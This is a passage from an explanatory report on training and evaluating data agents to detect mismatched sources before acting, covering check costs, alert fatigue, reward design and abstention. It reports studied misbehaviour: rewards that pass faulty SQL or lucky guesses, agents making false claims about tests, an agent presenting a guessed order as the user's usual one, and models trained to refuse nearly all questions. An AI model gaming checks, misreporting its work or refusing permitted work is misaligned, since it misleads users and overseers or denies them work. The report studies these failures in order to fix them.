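The check on the payment saves more than 30 times what it costs, and would be worth running even if only one payment in 1,600 had a mismatch. For the draft list, the false alarms alone cost more than the check saves. That check would be worth running only if more than 7% of the lists had a mismatch.

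An action is easy to reverse only if somebody notices that it was wrong. If the shop places the order from the draft list without reading it, L is the cost of the unwanted stock. The probability p is highest when an agent first combines two sources or when a supplier has changed its system, so the slower checks are most useful then.

A mismatch usually affects many actions, and one check can cover them all. In the refund example, comparing the fees with bank payments would have saved £12, which may not justify half an hour's work. With 30,000 similar customers, the same comparison would save about £120,000 and might take hardly any longer.

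### Choosing between strict and lenient tests

Chen and colleagues measured detection and false-alarm rates for real tools in their experiment with PrismaDV. They planted errors in five datasets and ran 60 programs on 25 damaged batches each. Of the 1,500 combinations of program and batch, 827 were safe because the errors didn't matter to that program, and 673 were faulty.

Suppose that 5% of batches are faulty, running a test costs nothing, and a false alarm costs £100. The last column shows how large the loss from a faulty batch must be before the test is worth using:

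| Test | Faulty cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Worth using if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ with suggested rules | 83% | 84% | £1,913 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 33% | £801 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 55% | 14% | £471 |
| Stop and inspect every batch | 100% | 100% | £1,900 |

Deequ's suggested rules flagged safe and faulty cases about equally often, so their alarms did not help tell the two apart. This is partly because Chen and colleagues used the rules without editing them, as engineers normally would. The experiment also concerned errors within single tables, and the rates could be quite different for mismatches between sources.

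The best check depends on how much a faulty batch costs. PrismaDV with GPT-5 raised the fewest false alarms but missed 45% of the faulty cases. If a faulty batch costs more than about £1,540, PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash is better, despite raising more false alarms. Above roughly £6,100, inspecting every batch is better than using either version.

### False alarms and the people who receive them

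When mismatches are rare, most alarms are false even if the check is good. At the rates in the example above, 20 out of 1,000 payments have a mismatch, and the check finds 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound payments, so only 14% of the alarms are correct. Adding checks makes this worse. If ten independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, a sound payment has a 40% chance of setting off at least one.

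People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss the real ones too, so they catch fewer errors. If a user acts on only one alarm in ten, the benefit of checking the payment falls from £1,600 to £160.

Hospitals have long dealt with this in software that warns about prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that staff at different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions. One medical centre's system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre replaced it with a more selective version that produced 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

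Grading alerts by severity can help. At a hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions concerned, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the wording alone does not explain the gap. A similar scheme for a data agent would block an irreversible payment until somebody resolves the mismatch, and would list minor doubts as caveats in the report. It should also combine alerts with the same cause, so that a currency error in 3,000 rows leads to one question.

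Users of AI agents show the same habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people with dangerous commands, and Hyrax reports that they blocked 143 of 1,053. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over time. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making the classifier the default. Dangerous commands may also be easier for software to recognize than a data mismatch, such as a fee that leaves out a discount.

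The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. The higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. An agent calculating refunds could therefore start by showing its description of the two sources, including the line "fee: list price or price paid, unknown". Someone in billing could then mention the discount before the agent issues any refunds.

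## Training agents to check before they act

Unlike the PRVR procedure, which only changed how Claude Haiku 4.5 worked, training changes the model itself and could make it check its data even when no prompt asks it to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely.

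### Why the reward must pay for stopping

If an agent earns 1 for a correct final action and 0 for anything else, it can gain by repairing a mismatch, because the repair makes a correct action possible. But it never gains by stopping. Even if there is a 90% chance that the data contain a mismatch it can't repair, acting earns 0.1 on average and stopping earns 0.

A different reward can change this:

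- A correct action or a justified flag earns 1.
- A silently wrong action earns −k.
- A needless flag earns −m.

Write p for the probability of a mismatch that the agent can't repair, and assume that it acts correctly if there is none. Acting then earns (1 − p) − pk on average, and flagging earns p − (1 − p)m. Flagging pays more when

p − (1 − p)m > (1 − p) − pk.

Collecting the terms gives p(1 + k) > (1 − p)(1 + m), and therefore

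p > (1 + m) / (2 + m + k).

With k = 3 and m = 0, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%:

| Probability of an unrepairable mismatch | Average reward for acting | Average reward for flagging |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

These values are only an illustration. For a payment that nobody can recover, a trainer might set k to 18, which lowers the threshold to 5%. If needless flags are expensive, raising m to 1 with k at 3 increases it to 33%. Trainers can choose both k and m based on the costs that determine whether a check is worth running.

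### Right results from wrong queries

A grading program can also give full reward to faulty work. To train a model to write SQL, researchers usually run its query on a database and compare the result with that of a reference query. The faulty join of revenue and units would pass this test on any database where each customer buys one product through one channel. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) measured an average false-positive rate of 32.8% for rewards of this kind.

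The training examples had errors too. Zhu and Choi had experts review 2,500 of them, and the experts corrected 61%. A model trained on the corrected examples was 11% to 16% more accurate than the same model trained on the original set.

Zhu and Choi also found that trained models ignored the notes supplied with questions and relied on general knowledge of the subject. An agent that does this could overlook a note that York's amounts include tax. They therefore added a reward for using the notes, and a test of whether two queries are equivalent rather than whether their results happen to agree. With these changes, the model Kimi-K2.6 answered 93.8% of questions correctly on a corrected benchmark, close to the estimated 93.0% for people.

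In *Reward Blindness*, Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that training has no systematic tendency to remove an error if queries with the error earn the same average reward as queries without it. They illustrate this with a simulation that didn't involve a language model. Join errors that never changed the result stayed at 20% after 2,000 training steps, while errors in filter conditions fell to 0.4%.

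In another version, 30% of the join errors changed the result. After 500 steps, a reward based only on results reduced join errors to 5.4%. Adding an automatic check of the joins to the reward reduced them to 2.1%. When the check missed 10% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound joins, the figure was 3.3%. Calculating grain could serve as such a check.

### DataPRM and the scoring of single steps

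A reward for the final answer also doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward model, or PRM, is a second model that scores each step of an agent's work. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested three general PRMs on data analysis. They had an agent attempt each task up to 16 times and used each PRM to choose the best attempt. None of the PRMs did better than taking the most common answer.

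The general process reward models (PRMs) missed silent errors because they mainly evaluated the agent's code, not its output. In one case, the agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The PRM accepted the step because the code had run and saved an image, but the image had no such zone. The PRMs also gave low scores to useful exploration. When an agent guesses a column name and gets an error, the error gives it information about the file, but the PRMs often treated such errors as fatal.

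Qiu and colleagues trained a small model, DataPRM, to inspect the data itself:

1. It reads the task, the agent's work so far and its own earlier verdicts.
2. It writes and runs code on the data, over several rounds if necessary. It can also send questions about documents and images to other models.
3. It scores the latest step and gives a reason.

A correct step scores 1 and an error that ruins the solution scores 0. An error that the agent can correct after seeing the result, such as a wrong file path, scores 0.5.

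The researchers created more than 7,000 training examples using scientific analysis files from the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model wrote many of the questions, and another model attempted each question four times. The researchers kept the attempts only if the final answers were not all the same. A language model then scored each step, using categories of error that people had verified. In 100 spot checks, its scores were right 86% of the time.

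This selection could exclude the mismatches that are hardest to notice. If all four attempts overlook the tax in York's figures and give the same wrong answer, the procedure discards all four.

With 16 attempts per task, the methods chose correct solutions at these rates:

| Method for choosing an attempt | DABStep, all tasks | DABStep, hard tasks | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, a general PRM | 34.2% | 26.7% | 20.5% |
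| Most common answer | 38.0% | 30.7% | 23.1% |
| The agent's own model as reviewer | 39.8% | 32.8% | 24.4% |
| DataPRM | 40.9% | 33.9% | 25.6% |

DABStep consists of multi-step financial questions, and the researchers used 78 scientific tasks from ScienceAgentBench. DataPRM did best although it is about 58 times smaller than the agent's own model, but on ScienceAgentBench it beat selecting the most common answer by only two tasks. Inspecting the data accounts for only part of the gain. On DABStep, a version that couldn't run code reached 38.9%. Running code raised this to 39.8%, and the intermediate score of 0.5 accounted for the rest of the gain.

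The researchers then used DataPRM to train an agent by reinforcement learning. The reward for an attempt was

0.5 × (final result) + 0.5 × (average step score).

If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the final result, the program replaced the score with that result. The trained agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two data analysis tests. It outperformed the same model trained on final results alone, whose reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps.

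This reward still favours guessing over stopping. If a refusal counts as a wrong result, an agent that takes three perfect steps and then declines to answer earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. An agent that makes one fatal error in four steps but reaches the right answer by luck earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875.

### Rewarding an agent for waiting until it has enough evidence

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a training method that gives lucky guesses no such advantage. In one task, an object lies under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted two cups without finding it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The method gives a guess at this point a reward of about −7.4, whether or not it is right, while lifting another cup earns about 0.

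The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs. The simulator has the rules of the game built in, so it can calculate the exact probability of each possible answer from what the agent has seen. It uses these probabilities to work out how an ideal player would act, and rewards the agent for acting the same way. The reward depends on the evidence the agent has collected, not on the object's actual location.

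The researchers trained three small models that process images as well as text. None of the tasks involved joining data. HiddenGames, which supplied the training tasks, includes Minesweeper and searches for hidden objects. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small movable window. RoboQuest consists of robot tasks in simulated kitchens. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was:

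| Benchmark | Used in training? | Before training | Trained on final results | Trained with verifiable beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | Yes, with other games | 24.7% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Pro-Worlds | No | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.2% |
| RoboQuest | No | 34.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% |

The models improved because they waited for more evidence. The share of premature answers fell from 76–87% to 44–46%. Given the same amount of evidence, the models were no more accurate than before training.

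Before each action, the agent had to list the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and they had listed more than one answer, untrained models chose one anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% after training. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Argo-Bench when it wrote that its count of location reports was uncertain but filed the count anyway.

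Rewarding only the accuracy of the list did not help. One model's accuracy on HiddenGames barely changed, from 24.5% to 24.6%, and its accuracy on RoboQuest fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Teaching data agents to write better caveats might therefore do little to stop them from acting on doubtful figures.

The method also raised the share of attempts that ended without an answer from about 1% to 9% for two of the three models. Between 10% and 15% of all attempts ended in a wrong answer even though the agent had seen enough to get it right.

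### How training tasks could be built

No published study appears to have trained agents directly on mismatched joins, units or periods. Applying verifiable beliefs to data would require a simulator that computes which explanations of a figure remain possible after each file the agent reads. A simulator could do this if a program had generated the data.

Suppose an agent has to split a stock order between Leeds and York in proportion to sales before tax. The program generates four copies of the shop's files. Each copy shows 65 for Leeds, before tax, and 60 for York:

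| Copy | What York's 60 means | Are York's receipts included? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sales before tax | Yes | Split 65 to 60 |
| B | Sales including 20% tax | Yes | Split 65 to 50 |
| C | Sales before tax | No | Flag |
| D | Sales including 20% tax | No | Flag |

Copies C and D look identical to the agent, so a reward based on the evidence would score a flag the same in both. A reward based on the true figures would score the flag as needless in C and justified in D.

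The program has to keep the meaning of York's figure where the agent can't read it, as RADAR does with its corrected tables. The scoring can follow *AgentAbstain* (2026), which pairs tasks in which an agent should act with tasks in which it should not, and scores both.

Agents may find shortcuts through such tasks. An agent that flags whenever the receipts are missing, and otherwise uses the figures unchanged, gets A, C and D right without opening a receipt. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with solvers built to take shortcuts. Its questions are about a fictional company with generated sales, support and call records. One solver ignores a condition in the question, another reads one table instead of joining two, and a third adds up every row. If any solver gets the right answer, the researchers change the data or replace the question.

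To defeat solvers that don't check all of a question's conditions, they add rows that meet all but one. The shop's files could similarly include receipts from the wrong year, so that an agent has to read them to know whether they answer the question.

Gruenbaum and colleagues also include questions that the data can't answer. The language model that proposes such a question has to name the missing table or column, and a program rejects the question if the database contains that information. A trainer could also require flags to name what is missing, so that "York's tax status is unknown" earns the reward but a general warning doesn't. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model trained to explain what is missing when it declines to answer. Its explanations were more useful after training.

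Another precaution is to test whether a task requires the data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on existing data-analysis benchmarks without giving them the files. On one benchmark, QRData, accuracy fell by only 40.5% from its level with the files. The researchers now give each question to five models without the files and remove it if at least three answer correctly.

They also used their system to create training data. An agent explored real datasets and wrote questions and reference answers, and a language model then filtered the questions and the recorded solutions. Training on 2,000 of these solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard DABStep tasks from 2.9% to 33.1%. On 90 biology tasks of a kind not used in training, its score rose from 6.7% to 21.1%. But if the agent overlooks a mismatch when writing a question, its reference answer will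 contain the resulting error. Deliberately adding the mismatches when generating the data avoids this problem.

### Agents that flag everything

If half of the training tasks call for a flag and a needless flag carries no penalty, an agent that flags every task earns 0.5 on average. With k = 3, an agent that always acts earns −1. An agent that can't yet tell the tasks apart therefore does best by flagging all of them, and it may stop exploring before it learns anything better.

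*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information. A fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing led one of them to refuse 99.9% of questions.

The size of a penalty can also have abrupt effects. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). When the penalty was below a critical value, the model still answered most problems on which its success rate before training had been below λ/(1 + λ). At four times the critical penalty, it declined at least 99% of problems, including those it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

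At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it was more selective, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others. The 20% threshold derived earlier therefore marks when flagging is worthwhile, but training may not produce an agent that flags at that point. Results were more encouraging in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), where moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

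Even an agent that flags correctly in training may flag too often in use, because mismatches are rarer in real tasks. Suppose half of the training tasks have an unrepairable mismatch, and a clue is three times as common in those tasks as in the others. An agent that sees the clue in training should put the probability of such a mismatch at 75%. If only 2% of real tasks have one, the same clue raises the probability to 6%, which is below the 20% threshold. Using realistic proportions in training would avoid this error but give the agent few mismatches to learn from.

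Evaluations can reveal excessive flagging if they count it separately from wrong answers. Gruenbaum and colleagues asked nine models 33 questions three times each, and classed a refusal to answer an answerable question as a false abstention. The last column applies the reward with k = 3 and m = 0 to their results, with nothing for a missing answer:

| Model | Correct | Wrong answers | False abstentions | No answer | Average reward |
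|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.8% | 0 | 10 | 13 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 0 | 17 | 16 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.7% | 4 | 7 | 21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.7% | 17 | 13 | 0 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42.4% | 41 | 14 | 2 | −0.82 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar accuracy, but only GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers. If a wrong answer leads to a wrong payment, GPT-5.5 would be the safer choice. The test used one fictional company and didn't focus on mismatched sources. All these models are also older than today's leading ones.

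Another way to test an agent's flags is to make it answer the questions it flagged, then compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a trained model was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer and on 10.9% of those it declined but was then made to answer. If a data agent did equally well on both groups, its flags would be no better than random.

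### Planted faults and unfamiliar mismatches

An agent might learn to recognize the faults that a program plants without learning to check data in general. For example, if the program always multiplies a tenth of the rows by 1,000, the agent only has to look for unusually large values. It would then miss York's tax, which changes every row by the same modest factor.

*RITE* (2026) plants silent errors in the tools of online-shopping agents. Altered numbers were the easiest to notice. The hardest was a category at the wrong level of detail, followed by a category replaced with a similar one. Numbers are also the easiest thing for a program to alter, so a simple error generator would mostly give agents practice on the easier errors.

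Some planted faults also make no difference to the task. An agent that only has to say which town sold more doesn't need to flag a fault in York's figure, because Leeds is ahead whether that figure is 60 or 50. The training program should therefore calculate the right action with and without the fault, and reward a flag only if the two actions differ.

General habits probably transfer to new tasks better than knowledge of particular faults. *MiRL* (2026) analyses 12,746 mistakes by agents that work through a computer's command line. Eight common types accounted for 52% of them. The most common, making false claims about tests, can occur in almost any task. Many of the rest depended on a detail of one task and rarely carried over to others. A data agent could count rows before and after a join in many tasks, but knowing that York's figures include tax would help in only one shop.

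In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a 2026 study of error recovery, a user asked an agent to reorder his usual restaurant meal. Without checking his past orders, the model Kimi-K3 chose a plausible combination of dishes, called it his usual order and continued for 40 steps without noticing the mistake. When a weaker model trained to recover from errors took over at the point of the mistake, it recognized that it needed the past orders. This is a single case, but the error resembles an agent guessing what "active customer" means when a written definition is available.

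Researchers could test whether training transfers to data by leaving entire kinds of mismatch out of the training. For example, they could train an agent on mismatched units and time periods, then test it on mismatched definitions. They could also test it on files without mismatches and on real mismatches that a company has already found and corrected, using the corrected records as the answers.
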